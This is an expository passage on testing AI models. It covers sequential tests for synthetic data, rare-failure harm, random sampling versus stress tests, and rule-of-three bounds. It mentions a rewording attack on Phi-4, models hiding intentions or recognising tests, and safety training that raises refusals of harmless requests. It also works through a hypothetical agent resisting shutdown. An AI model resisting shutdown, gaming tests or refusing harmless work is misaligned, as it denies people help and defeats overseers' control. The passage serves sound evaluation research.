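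Developers cannot tell from theory whether a particular synthetic dataset helps, so they have to check on real data. In *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a test that uses as little real data as possible. It compares a model trained with the synthetic data to one trained without it on successive batches of real examples, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In one case it needed 680 real examples, while another method that could stop early needed about 1,410 and two methods with a fixed sample size used 2,000.

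The test assumes that synthetic data cannot make the model worse on average. Safety training may break that assumption, for example by making a model refuse more harmless requests. The experiments also involved tasks such as scheduling wireless traffic, where every example yields a useful measurement. A failure that occurs once in 35,000 replies would require far more than 680 examples.

### Why ordinary use may be the wrong target

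Even a perfect sample of ordinary use is not always the best test set, because a very rare failure can account for most of the harm. Suppose a botched ordinary answer does 1 unit of harm, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations does a million units. The rare failure then adds an average of 0.1 units per conversation, while ordinary failures, at model A's rate of about 0.2%, add 0.002. The rare failure accounts for about 98% of the expected harm, but a random sample of a million conversations would probably not contain it.

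Attackers make frequencies in past use even less informative, because they search for weaknesses that ordinary users find only by accident, and they reuse the ones that work. In the experiment on wording, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request was five in a trillion, but for a rewrite with much the same meaning it was about one in 670. An attacker who found that rewrite could repeat it a few thousand times to get a harmful answer. Security depends on how much effort it takes to find such a weakness, which a log of ordinary use does not measure.

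Logs of past conversations don't contain the situations that a model's new abilities create. The first model that can make payments will have to handle fraudulent invoices, disputed refunds and users who change their minds after the money has gone, none of which appear in conversations with a model that couldn't make payments. Williams and colleagues concede that even stratified sampling would not be enough if old conversations don't lead the new model to use its new abilities.

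A model's behaviour also affects what people ask of it. If model A became known for handling distress well, more people in crisis might turn to it. If crises then rose from 2% to 4% of its use, its overall failure rate would rise from 0.198% to 0.296% without any change in its behaviour.

For a model that hides bad intentions, Wu and Hilton suggest a deliberately unrepresentative distribution that gives every situation that might arise in real use some small probability. Testers would estimate the chance of a catastrophic action across this distribution. This would cover situations missing from a sample of ordinary use, but it requires estimating extremely small probabilities in large models, which nobody can yet do. Testers would also need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

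### What each kind of test can show

The usual reply to these objections, which Williams and colleagues give, is that developers need both kinds of test because they measure different things. A random sample can show how often a model fails in situations like those in recent use. A *stress test*, which deliberately puts the model in a difficult or tempting situation, can show what it is capable of doing there.

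| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Some failures in a random sample | An estimate of the failure rate in similar use | Rarer failures, attackers and new abilities |
| No failures in n random conversations | A failure rate below about 3/n in similar use | Anything the judge misses |
| A failure in a stress test | The model can fail in this way | How often such situations arise |
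| No failures in n stress tests | A failure rate below about 3/n in situations from the same source | Situations nobody thought of, and whether the model recognised the test |

Searching for failures as hard as possible does not replace either kind. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others because people looked in the wrong place or stopped too soon.

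Together, the two kinds of test can also support a conclusion that neither could support alone. Suppose a developer searches a million random agent sessions and finds none in which the agent both learns that it will be shut down and has a way to prevent it. By the rule of three, such situations occur in fewer than about three in a million sessions. If the model tries to prevent the shutdown in 5% of stress tests, and would do so equally often in real use, then it makes such an attempt in fewer than about one in 6.7 million sessions. With random sampling alone, it would take 20 million sessions without an attempt to support that bound.

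The 5% may be too low if the model recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason. But the situation is so rare that even a model that tried to prevent every shutdown would try in at most three in a million sessions. That bound holds only while people use the agent as they did when the developer collected the sessions. If a company starts routinely telling its agents about planned replacements, the developer will have to count again in new sessions.
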